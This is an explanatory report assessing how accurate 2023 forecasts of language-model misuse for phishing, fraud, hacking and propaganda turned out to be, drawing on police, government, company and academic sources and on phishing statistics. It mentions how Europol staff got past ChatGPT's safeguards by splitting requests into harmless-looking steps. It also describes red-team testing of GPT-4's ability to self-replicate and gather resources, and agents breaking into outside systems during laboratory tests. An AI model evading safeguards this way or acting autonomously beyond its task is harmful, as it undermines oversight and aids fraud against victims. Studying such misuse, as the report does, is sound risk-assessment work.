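# How accurate were early predictions of language model misuse by criminals and propagandists?

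## What counts as misuse of a language model, and how can it be measured?

A language model, or LLM, is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and writes text and code on request. Misuse means deliberately using one to commit a crime or deceive the public, for example by writing scam messages, producing malicious software or running fake social media accounts. The subject drew wide attention after the chatbot ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Between December 2022 and January 2024, police forces, governments, think tanks, AI companies and security firms published predictions of how criminals and propagandists would use ChatGPT and later models.

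Whether those predictions came true depends on what they meant. Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get someone to reveal a password, open a harmful file or pay money. The prediction "criminals will use ChatGPT for phishing" is true if one fraudster tried it once, even if there were no extra victims.

### From chatbot to agent

ChatGPT was a free chatbot that could answer follow-up questions and help programmers find bugs in code. OpenAI (2022) also wrote in the launch post that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, that slightly rewording a question could change the answer, and that it sometimes followed harmful instructions despite efforts to make it refuse them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, it declined questions about current topics, citing a lack of internet access. A criminal could use it to draft a scam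 email, but had to find the victim and send the message without its help.

Over the next four years the models improved, and developers connected them to tools. One rough measure is Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give a score of 12.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024, about 20% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and 60% for its successor Claude 4.5 later that year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A review from November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), reports that the leading models are particularly good at finding software vulnerabilities and writing malicious code.

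An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out a series of actions by itself. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how programmers came to use agents. At first they copied code from a chat window and ran it by hand. Then code editors began sending the relevant files to the model with each request. In the newest tools, the model's output includes commands, such as an instruction to write a file, and a program repeatedly carries out these commands and returns the results to the model. A forecast from early 2023 that named no date or type of system could therefore be wrong about the chatbots of its time but right about the agents of 2026.

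The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse belongs under malicious use. It does not include cases in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems during laboratory tests, because no person was using the agent to commit a crime. Those cases are evidence of what agents can do, but not of what criminals do with them. Deepfakes (synthetic images, voices or videos that pass as a real person) mostly come from other kinds of model, but they are hard to leave out entirely because official statistics often group them with text as "AI".

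### One scam email, four claims

Business email compromise is a fraud in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. For example, the accounts clerk of a building firm might receive an email that appears to come from a regular supplier, mentions a real project and asks the clerk to pay the next invoice into a new bank account.

The weakest claim about the email is that a language model is capable of writing it, which anyone with an account can test in a minute. A stronger claim is that criminals actually use models to write such emails. The email alone rarely proves this, because software for detecting machine-written text makes mistakes. The criminal's chat history or the AI company's logs would be better evidence.

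Use does not always lead to harm. The firm's spam filter may stop the email, or the clerk may phone the supplier to check. The firm loses money only if the clerk pays, and that loss is the harm most warnings were about.

Uplift is the extra harm an attacker causes with a language model, compared with what the same attacker would have caused without it. Fraudsters can write an invoice email themselves, copy an old template or pay somebody with better English. If a criminal would otherwise have sent a template, and the clerk would still have paid, the model added nothing to the loss even though it wrote the whole email. It also added nothing if it only saved the criminal an hour of typing, unless the criminal spent that hour on another victim.

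A closely related idea, marginal risk, is central to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper about models that anyone can download and run. Marginal risk is the risk such models add to what already exists, such as older technology or models that only their developers host. The paper checks seven earlier analyses of misuse against a six-step framework, one step of which is evidence of marginal risk. Four of the seven, on spear phishing (phishing aimed at a chosen person), cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, lacked that step. The paper does not call those four studies flawed, but it argues that they do not show an increase in risk on their own. It also observes that email filters work against phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, so existing filters may still stop messages written by a model.

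Specialists disagree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how four organisations use the word. The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, applies it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and gives no method for measuring it. OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next. Company safety rules can be similarly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for setting its danger threshold at "material uplift" without specifying how much uplift is material.

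The cleanest way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without a model and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated, and would have done better anyway. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists ways a trial can still go wrong. For example, members of the comparison group may secretly use a chatbot, or the developer may update the model halfway through. The results also apply only to the model, task and kind of participant studied. Trials measure performance on a task rather than money lost to fraud, and researchers can't randomly assign working fraudsters to go without ChatGPT for a year.

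### Harm as a product of three numbers

The harm from a type of crime over a year can be written as

harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success

and uplift is the harm with language models minus the harm without them. Murray and colleagues use a slightly finer version in their risk models, splitting attempts into the number of criminals and the number of attempts each makes per year. The predictions of 2023 concerned different terms of this product, though forecasters seldom spelled out which.

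| Kind of prediction | Term | For the invoice email |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners will commit crimes that used to need skill | Attempts (more criminals) | People who could not write a convincing business email start sending them |
| Criminals will work on a larger scale | Attempts (more per criminal) | One gang writes to thousands of firms instead of hundreds |
| Messages will be harder to resist | Success rate | More clerks believe the email and pay |
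| Criminals will reach richer or better-defended victims | Loss per success | The gang goes after large companies with large invoices |

The top row is the claim that language models lower the barrier to entry, meaning the skill, money or contacts a person needs to commit a given crime.

It is risky to infer harm from one term. Suppose a gang sends 10,000 invoice emails a year, one in 2,000 leads to a payment, and the average payment is $20,000. That makes five payments and $100,000. If a language model lets the gang send 20,000 emails at the same success rate, the harm doubles. But if the extra emails make clerks more careful and the success rate falls to one in 4,000, the gang is back to five payments and $100,000, so uplift is zero even though attempts have doubled. Small gains can also compound, so that a 20% rise in each of the three terms increases the harm by 73%.

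The success rate is itself the product of the chances of success at each step of an attack. The email has to get past the filter, the clerk has to believe it, the bank has to let the transfer through, and the gang has to move the money before anyone freezes the account. Murray and colleagues treat attacks this way. Better writing mainly makes the clerk more likely to believe the email. If clerks already believed nine in ten of the emails that reached them, perfect prose could raise the gang's income by no more than a ninth. Improved phishing text would matter a great deal if attacks failed mostly because clerks doubted the emails, but hardly at all if they failed mostly because banks blocked the transfers.

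Murray and colleagues estimated the number of criminals, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage for nine kinds of cyberattack. They asked nine security experts about one kind and had language models play the experts for the other eight. In seven of the nine cases, the estimated harm was higher with the AI of the time than without it, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. These estimates are judgements rather than observations of crime, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The human experts differed much more over the numbers of criminals and attempts and the amount of damage than over the chance that an attack would succeed, partly because a probability cannot exceed one. Still, early warnings of a mass of new criminals depended on the quantities about which the experts agreed least.

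The formula fits propaganda less well because there is no agreed unit for the loss. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive campaign to shape the opinions of a target audience. Its attempts are posts or articles, and it succeeds when real people read and believe them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI-written content can be as effective as human writing at changing beliefs in experiments, and that its real-world use for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. A propagandist who already employs competent writers does not become more persuasive by using a model that matches them, so any uplift has to come from lower cost or greater volume.

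### Where the evidence comes from

Laboratory experiments establish capability by having a researcher get a model to write malicious code or a phishing email and show that it works. Hughes and colleagues consider this a poor guide to what criminals take up, because experienced, well-equipped researchers can do things that an ordinary fraudster cannot, or has no reason to do. They compare it with Rowhammer, an intricate attack on computer memory that researchers know well and criminals largely ignore. A ready-made script may do the same job with less effort. Experiments can also understate the capability available to criminals, since this year's model may do more than the one tested last year. Murray and colleagues looked for standard tests to use in their estimates and found none that suited social engineering, the manipulation of people, which the invoice email relies on.

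Evidence of use comes largely from AI companies, which hold the records of what people ask their models to do. A takedown report describes accounts or campaigns that a company found and removed for abuse. It can document a criminal's requests in detail, but it includes only the abuse that the company caught on its own service. The number of banned accounts also depends on how much the company spends on looking for abuse, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, points out. A doubling of bans may reflect twice as many criminals or a better detection team. Takedown reports also leave out abuse of models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer does not see what users do with them, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* explains. A company that closes an account will often not know whether any victim paid.

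Researchers can also study misuse through what criminals write on underground forums. Hughes and colleagues did a keyword search of CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from these forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, and later extended the data to July 2026. They concluded that adoption had been patchy, but this applies only to the people who use these forums and channels. The forums are open to anyone, so the data leave out invitation-only groups, larger criminal organisations and people who talk only in private. The researchers reply that if the tools were transforming crime elsewhere, a trade in guides and services would normally have appeared on the open forums. That argument is reasonable for crimes in which people sell to one another, but weaker for a gang that has no reason to share its methods.

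The choice of threads also affects what a study finds. Hughes and colleagues had a language model search for threads about AI-assisted coding and hacking. It selected 2,603, about a fifth of which proved irrelevant when people read them. Random samples of the same data showed that other uses of AI were far more common, so the selected threads alone would have given a false picture.

Complaints to the police come closest to measuring harm. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers reports to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 22,364 complaints linked to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. A complaint needs only to mention AI to be counted as linked to it. Most victims cannot know whether AI wrote the message that deceived them, and the FBI concludes that many do not realise how far AI may be involved. Complaints that mentioned AI account for about 8% of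 investment fraud losses ($632 million of more than $8 billion), but the true share could be well above that. The count could include people who lost money on a fake "AI trading" scheme even if a human wrote every message. The category also mixes cloned voices and fake videos with text.

Security companies publish some of the most striking figures, and they sell protection against the threat they measure. Hughes and colleagues see a clear incentive to present small experiments by criminals as a major phenomenon, and note that the data behind reports from security and AI companies are generally not public. An extreme case is a 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the paper's four authors worked at MIT and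 two at the security firm Safe Security. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* gives the paper's exact figure as 80.83% and quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont calling the findings almost complete nonsense. MIT took the paper off its website and announced a revised version, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. The FBI has 16 ransomware complaints for 2025 that mention AI. That number is no better as an estimate, because a company with locked files doesn't see which tools the attackers used to prepare the attack.

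Incident databases collect press reports of harm from AI, so their contents depend on what journalists choose to cover. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the best known, the AI Incident Database, as neither complete nor representative. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, and the reports that volunteers submit are a small fraction of those published and almost all in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that large AI companies from the English-speaking world are overrepresented. A fake invoice that costs a builder $20,000 is unlikely to make the news, whereas a cloned voice of a company director might. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the bias also changes over time, because growing public interest in AI brings in more reports, while incidents that have become routine stop getting coverage.

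For these reasons, a rise in recorded AI incidents is hard to interpret. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three factors that such a rise can reflect: how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the technology, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. Their test case, chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, is not about misuse but raises the same counting problem. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, which covered two people, and twelve for 2025, which covered anywhere from about 10,000 to 110,000 cases because some entries described whole groups of users. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate, and recording the lack of one as the finding, when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of a hundred or experts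 cannot agree on a range.

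## What did police, governments, think tanks, AI labs and sceptics predict in 2023?

Most forecasters in 2023 expected criminals to use language models to write better phishing messages, and several expected beginners to attempt crimes that had been too difficult for them. They disagreed about how much this would matter. The sceptics thought that a shortage of convincing text had never held propagandists and phishers back, so cheaper or better text would change little.

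### How the forecasters worked

The Innovation Lab of Europol, the European Union's police agency, held workshops in which specialists in organised crime, cybercrime, counterterrorism and other fields looked for ways to abuse ChatGPT. They used GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, shortly before Europol published *ChatGPT* (2023) on 27 March, so Europol checked the criminal uses again on GPT-4. It found that all of them still worked, in some cases with more advanced answers. Europol acknowledged that everything ChatGPT told its staff was already freely available on the internet, but argued that the model made this information much easier to understand and act on. The public version of the report does not compare ChatGPT with a search engine (a longer version is for police only), so it is evidence of what the model could do rather than of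 how much it would help criminals beyond existing tools.

OpenAI ran a larger test before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. From August 2022 it recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red teaming. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model, acknowledges that these experts were often highly educated and typically had ties to Western, English-speaking countries. OpenAI thought its way of recruiting them probably favoured risks that already worried academics and AI companies. It also asked forecasters with proven track records to predict how its approach to releasing GPT-4 might speed up competition between AI developers. The system card contains no such forecast for fraud, hacking or propaganda.

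The most detailed predictions about propaganda date from before ChatGPT. In October 2021, OpenAI and research centres at Stanford and Georgetown brought together 30 specialists in AI, influence operations and policy. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) drew on that workshop but did not present its conclusions as the participants' consensus. One critical unknown it listed was when easy-to-use text generators would become available to the public. By the time the paper came out in January 2023, ChatGPT had been free to use for about six weeks.

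Two British government documents relied partly on intelligence, which outsiders can't check. The UK government published *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* in October 2023, shortly before it hosted a summit on AI safety. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which assesses cyber threats to the UK, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* on 24 January 2024. Its analysts combined classified material with academic research and industry knowledge. In December 2023, a think tank at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, published *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, a study based on interviews with more than 50 experts. Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) argued that the technology mostly made existing threats faster and larger, and that recognising this should dampen "unwarranted hysteria".

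In January 2023, the security company BlackBerry surveyed 1,500 IT and cybersecurity decision-makers in North America, the UK and Australia. BlackBerry's *IT Leaders Predict ChatGPT-Enabled Cyberattacks Are Imminent* reported that 51% expected a successful cyberattack credited to ChatGPT within a year and 78% expected one within two years. These are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If all 1,500 had thought an attack 60% likely and answered yes, the result would have been 100%. The prediction also doesn't specify who must credit ChatGPT with the attack, and a newspaper could do so on much weaker evidence than a court would want. The company's technology chief, who wrote up the results, also recommended replacing older security software with AI-driven products.

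The remaining forecasts are essays based on what researchers already knew about scams, spam filters and persuasion, rather than on new tests or surveys.

### What "almost certainly" means

Only the two British government documents attach probabilities to their claims. They use the probability yardstick, a scale that gives certain words a fixed range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
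| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The UK government wrote that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". On the yardstick, "unlikely" means that fully automated hacking had a chance of between one in four and about one in three of arriving within little more than a year, which is less reassuring than the word might sound.

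Some confident predictions also claimed very little. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, but it did not say by how much, so a handful of extra attacks with slightly worse effects would make the judgement true. Other predictions covered several crimes at once. The UK government thought it highly likely that criminals' use of generative AI would accelerate the frequency and sophistication of eight kinds of crime, including scams, ransomware and voice cloning. If scams had become more frequent while ransomware stayed the same, it would be unclear whether the prediction had come true.

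Some of the UK government's most striking claims don't use the probability yardstick. The government said synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, but the yardstick gives no range for "could", and the paper does not define a large proportion. The government also judged criminals "less likely" to succeed in creating novel malicious software with AI, which is a comparison with other uses rather than a probability.

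The forecasts' deadlines are imprecise. "By 2025" may mean before the year begins or before it ends, and the UK government's paper also refers to "the next 18 months", which would run to about April 2025. The NCSC variously used two years, eighteen months, "to 2025" and "before 2025". Its forecast also assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, by which it meant AI with a transformative effect on society. If attackers did much better than expected, the NCSC could argue that this assumption had failed, although it gave no test for recognising a breakthrough.

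### Phishing and scams

Europol's main worry about fraud was that language models would help criminals write good English. Spelling and grammar mistakes had given many scam emails away, but a criminal with only a basic command of the language could now convincingly imitate a company or a manager. Europol expected criminals to produce phishing and online fraud faster, more believably and on a much larger scale, which in the harm formula means both more attempts and a higher success rate. More believable phishing emails were also the most common fear in BlackBerry's survey, named by 53% of respondents.

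The NCSC went further, writing that by 2025 language models and other generative AI would make it difficult for everyone, however much they knew about security, to tell whether an email or password reset request was genuine. It used no probability word such as "likely", so the prediction reads as a certainty.

OpenAI's testers had concluded that GPT-4 was "not a ready-made upgrade" for manipulating people, because it struggled to identify targets and use recent information. It did write realistic messages when a tester supplied background on the target, and one tester used it to draft emails aimed at a particular company's employees. This suggests that GPT-4 would save criminals some writing time, but that they would still have to research their targets, which is most of the work.

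In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) thought that experiments with phishing emails missed the real danger, which was that a language model could conduct the conversation after the first email. Sending that email takes little effort, but the scammer may then spend weeks gaining a victim's trust before asking for money. Schneier and Raghavan recalled the researcher Cormac Herley's explanation that emails from supposed Nigerian princes are absurd because an obvious scam puts off everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer doesn't waste time on people who will back out before paying. If a language model conducts the conversation, the scammer spends almost no time on it and can pursue more sceptical people with a subtler story.

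Schneier and Raghavan predicted that one scammer with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of scams at once, in any language. They did not expect AI companies' safety rules to prevent this, because users had found ways around the restrictions on each new model within minutes, and Meta's LLaMA model, which had leaked online, could run on a powerful laptop. They thought the models' tendency to make things up confidently would help scammers, who have to improvise. They expected defences to catch up eventually, but gave no date for that or for the wave of scams.

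*How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, a June 2023 essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, was much more sceptical. They accepted that language models made it easier to write convincing spear phishing messages, but objected that analyses of such messages tended to stop when the victim clicks on a link or opens an attachment. For about 15 years, a click has often not been enough for an attack to succeed, because browsers and operating systems have their own protections. Filters also stop many messages from reaching the victim. They examine the sender and the link or attachment as well as the wording, so varying the wording helps an attacker only slightly, if at all.

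Their objection is strong against ordinary phishing and weaker against the scams that Schneier and Raghavan had in mind. A fraudster who befriends someone over several weeks and then asks for a bank transfer may never send a malicious link or attachment, so the software has little to detect. Kapoor and Narayanan made exceptions for voice cloning and fake sexual images of real people, where they saw both a new capability and inadequate defences. They cited voice-cloning scams in which an employee transferred €220,000 because he thought his boss had authorised it, and a couple paid 21,000 Canadian dollars to help a son who was not in trouble. Such scams can seriously harm one victim at a time without reaching millions of people.

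By the end of 2023, Janjeva and colleagues thought that fraudsters stood to benefit significantly from better-looking, more targeted messages, and that AI agents could eventually automate fraud attempts on a wide scale.

### Beginners, malicious software and automated hacking

Europol's staff got ChatGPT to produce basic criminal tools, such as fake login pages and malicious scripts. They bypassed its safeguards by splitting a request into steps that each looked harmless. Europol argued that even these basic tools gave people without technical knowledge a way to start. It called the outlook "grim" because the models would inevitably improve. It also foresaw dark AI, meaning chatbots offered to criminals without safety restrictions, and thought these might become an important criminal business. Europol gave no dates or probabilities for these predictions.

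The experts who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI found that it could explain some security flaws if the program was short enough for it to read in one go, but that it was poor at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. It was no better than existing software at researching targets or moving around a network. The Alignment Research Center separately tested whether early versions could act on their own, for example by carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person. It found them ineffective at the overall goal of gathering resources and copying themselves to new computers, but it had not tested the final version.

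The UK government thought generative AI would almost certainly keep lowering the barrier to entry for less sophisticated attackers, and would let them carry out attacks that had been beyond them. It also rated it highly likely that criminals would adopt the technology at the same rate as the general population. That is one of the easier claims to test, at least in principle, because surveys measure how many ordinary people use AI, but it is difficult to find a representative sample of criminals.

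The NCSC gave the most detailed forecast. It divided attackers into three groups and estimated how much AI would help each group over two years at different stages of an attack. These stages included reconnaissance (researching a target), lateral movement (getting from one computer to others on the same network) and exfiltration (copying data out).

| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised criminals | Hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
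|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing, stealing passwords and other social engineering | Uplift | Uplift | Significant (from a low base) |
| Malicious software and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate (from a low base) |
| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The scale has four unquantified levels, rising from minimal to moderate to "uplift" to significant. The biggest gain is for the least skilled group, in phishing and related techniques. The NCSC expected this to produce more successful break-ins to devices and accounts, which it thought would likely add to the global threat from ransomware. The NCSC was also almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay, so a beginner might benefit without using a language model.

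The NCSC was less consistent about malicious software. In its table, it gave beginners a moderate uplift, more than it gave organised criminals. But in the text of the assessment, it wrote that creating malicious software and exploits would still depend on human expertise, and that any limited uplift would highly likely go only to already capable attackers. Both could be true if beginners would produce slightly better versions of very poor tools, but the NCSC did not say this. It considered more advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025, partly because attackers would need good data, such as a large collection of existing malicious software, to train their own model.

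Janjeva and colleagues similarly expected AI to help less skilled people experiment with attacks that were new to them, but were unsure whether it would lead to kinds of attack that even the best hackers had never thought of.

### Propaganda

Goldstein and colleagues considered how language models might change who runs influence operations, how they run them and what they publish. Cheaper text might attract more propagandists, of different kinds, and give an advantage to firms that run campaigns for hire. It would make campaigns easier to scale up and reduce the cost of expensive techniques, such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it on others. New tactics might emerge, including chatbots that argue with people one to one. Messages might become more persuasive, particularly when the propagandist knows little about the audience's language or culture. They might also become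 harder to detect, because investigators often find fake accounts by looking for identical text.

The report supported these expectations with a few experiments. In one, researchers sent 7,132 American state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by students and half by GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics, and on others there was no detectable difference. A rough calculation of labour costs by Goldstein and colleagues also suggested that models would be cheaper than human writers for some campaigns.

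"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations" expressed high confidence in only one conclusion, that language models would be useful for influence operations. It described its projections of how the technology would develop as plausible futures, "not intended as explicit forecasts". OpenAI's website summary made the stronger claim that language models "will likely transform online influence operations". The accuracy of the prediction depends on which version is scored, because a few propagandists saving time would confirm that the models are useful, but not that they have transformed influence operations.

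Other forecasters mostly agreed with the bolder prediction. OpenAI's testers thought that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor, although its factual errors made it less useful where reliability mattered. The UK government expected the risks to politics and society to become as significant as the risks from cybercrime by 2025. Janjeva and colleagues were particularly worried about the last hours or days before an election, when there would be little time to expose a fake.

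Kapoor and Narayanan replied that writing disinformation had never been the hard part, and that getting it into people's feeds is much harder and generative AI does not make it easier. Their example was a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market in May 2023. The picture was crude, and an old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well. They attributed its effect to the blue verification badge on the account that posted it, which made the account look like a news organisation, and to the verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers that passed the picture on.

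In October, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand, as well as distribution, limits how much misinformation people read. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet most people read very few of them. A small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions reads most of them, and they have no trouble finding more. A larger supply would therefore matter only if many people were looking for misinformation and failing to find it. They also expected personalised messages to make little difference, because language models had no direct information about individual readers and studies of targeted political advertising had found mostly small effects.

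Simon, Altay and Mercier answered the fear of more convincing misinformation by comparing how much reliable and misleading news people read. If people read 50 reliable articles for every misleading one, and AI makes the reliable articles 1% more appealing, people read an extra half an article. Misleading articles would have to become 50% more appealing to gain as much. They estimated that misinformation would have to improve 20 to 100 times as much as reliable news to outweigh the gains in reliable news. This is a good argument against predictions of a general collapse in the accuracy of what people believe. It is less relevant to a campaign aimed at a small community or a close election, where a propagandist does not need to outweigh all the news.

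Sceptics and those who were worried were partly answering different questions. Goldstein and colleagues wrote mostly about propagandists' costs and methods, while Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote about audiences. Propagandists could all switch to language models without changing anyone's mind. The two groups disagreed most clearly about chatbots that talk to people individually. Goldstein and colleagues treated these as an important new tactic, but Simon and colleagues set aside chatbots that form relationships with people at scale as entirely speculative. Yet a chatbot that befriends someone would hold their attention and learn about them, which would weaken two of the sceptics' main objections. Simon and colleagues also noted that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies, and that the effects might be larger elsewhere.

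### The claims in checkable form

Few forecasters explained how to tell whether they had been right. The NCSC did say that growth in the number, complexity and impact of cyber operations would indicate that attackers had learned to use AI effectively. But attacks can increase for many other reasons, such as a new way of laundering ransom payments. The tests in the last column below are therefore this report's interpretations. They stay close to the original wording, but require evidence that AI made the difference wherever the claim implies it.

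| Claim | Forecaster | Horizon | Stated probability | What would count as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models will be useful for influence operations | Goldstein and colleagues | None | None ("high confidence") | Propagandists keep using models and save labour or gain reach |
| More, and more varied, propagandists will emerge | Goldstein and colleagues | None | None | Groups that could not afford campaigns before start running them with models |
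| ChatGPT will get the credit for a successful cyberattack | BlackBerry's respondents | January 2024 or January 2025 | None (51% and 78% of respondents) | An investigator with access to the evidence attributes a real break-in to help from ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 can rival human propagandists in many areas | OpenAI | At release | None | Readers find its propaganda as persuasive as human work |
| Phishing and online fraud will become faster, more believable and larger in scale | Europol | None | None | Attempts and success rates rise, and models account for part of the rise |
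| Dark AI may become a key criminal business | Europol | None | None ("may") | Sellers earn a steady income from many criminal customers |
| One scammer can run hundreds or thousands of scams at once | Schneier and Raghavan | "Now" (April 2023) | None | Investigators document a scam in which models hold most of the conversations at that scale |
| Disinformation and spear phishing will not become radically more effective | Kapoor and Narayanan | None | None ("we doubt") | Success rates stay close to those of earlier campaigns |
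| Generative AI will have modest effects on misinformation at best | Simon and colleagues | None | None | People's consumption of misinformation, and its influence on them, change little |
| Less sophisticated attackers will carry out attacks previously beyond them | UK government | 2025 | Almost certain (95–100%) | Beginners commit attacks that they could not have managed without AI |
| Criminals will adopt generative AI as fast as the general population | UK government | 2025 | Highly likely (80–90%) | The share of criminals using it tracks the share of the public |
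| Criminal use will make scams, ransomware and six other crimes more frequent and sophisticated | UK government | 2025 | Highly likely (80–90%) | Most of the eight crimes increase, partly because of AI |
| Generative AI will fully automate hacking | UK government | 2025 | Unlikely (25–35%) | A system completes a real intrusion, from choosing the target onwards, without human help |
| Synthetic media will make up a large proportion of online content | UK government | 2026 | None ("could") | A representative sample of online content exceeds a share fixed in advance |
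| AI agents will automate fraud attempts on a wide scale | Janjeva and colleagues | None | None ("could") | Agents find and approach victims in many cases with little human involvement |
| AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks | NCSC | January 2026 | Almost certain (95–100%) | Both are higher than they would have been without AI |
| AI-assisted break-ins will add to the ransomware threat | NCSC | January 2026 | Likely (55–75%) | Ransomware gangs gain access to victims through AI-assisted phishing or reconnaissance |
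| Attackers will achieve more advanced uses of AI | NCSC | Before 2025 | Unlikely (25–35%) | A real attack depends on AI for something harder than phishing or research, such as malicious software that evades filters |
| Capable groups will sell AI-enabled tools to other attackers | NCSC | 2025 and beyond | Almost certain (95–100%) | Working tools are on sale and buyers use them in attacks |

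## Did phishing emails become more numerous and harder to resist?

*AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Schneier on Security, 2024) states two of the most common predictions about phishing. Most warnings also implied a third, that more people would fall victim, and the three claims need separate tests.

### The number of attacks

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, publishes a quarterly count of phishing sites, the fake pages that phishing messages lead to, based on reports from its members and the public. It calls each site an attack. APWG (2026) recorded 3.76 million attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, a rise of about 1%. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists 1,069,681 attacks for that quarter, down from 1,130,393 in the same quarter a year earlier. June 2026 had 425,808 attacks, the most in any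 month since April 2023, which had 597,789.

That peak came five months after the release of ChatGPT, and no month in the following three years matched it. If chatbots had caused the peak, the count should have kept growing as more criminals started using them.

Complaints to the FBI about phishing and spoofing (faking the sender's identity) fell more sharply, from 298,878 in 2023 to 193,407 in 2024 and 191,561 in 2025. They dropped 36% in two years, although complaints of all kinds passed one million in 2025. Complaints about business email compromise rose 15% over the same period, from 21,489 to 24,768.

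Neither series measures how many phishing emails criminals send. APWG's count of phishing sites would miss an increase in emails per site, since one site can serve a single email or a million. APWG also counts distinct subject lines in the emails people forward to it, but this number is erratic. It fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the next. The count is also incomplete, because mail systems sometimes block people from forwarding a phishing email, even to report it. And it would rise without any increase in phishing if criminals used a language model to give every email a different subject line. The FBI counts complaints, and people may have stopped reporting messages that did them no harm.

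A second count of attacks moved in a similar way. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* statistics, which combine several feeds of reports, show 1,298,579 attacks from August to October 2025, 1,206,064 from November to January, and 1,028,332 from February to April 2026. The number of raw reports the center collected then rose by 43% between May and July. Phishing therefore seems to have increased in mid-2026, but one busy quarter does not establish a trend, and earlier increases faded.

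Some phishing has also moved away from email. Crane Authentication, an APWG member, found that phishing by text message grew by 40% between the first and second quarters of 2026, and phishing by phone call by 20%. Phishing could therefore be growing even if the number of phishing emails is flat, although scammers need a language model least for a two-line text message.

### The 1,265% increase

The most alarming figure came from SlashNext (2023), a company that sells email and messaging protection. It reported that malicious phishing emails rose by 1,265% between the last quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2023, to almost 14 times as many. In the headline of its press release, the company dated the increase from the launch of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Patrick Harr, attributed it partly to criminals using such tools.

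SlashNext had counted the phishing messages it detected in the traffic it could see, an average of about 31,000 a day. The analyst firm Osterman Research noted in *Some thoughts on SlashNext's 2023 report on phishing* (2023) that SlashNext did not disclose how many emails it had scanned. Without that number, nobody can turn the count into a rate. SlashNext would also have found more phishing if it had gained customers or improved its detection software.

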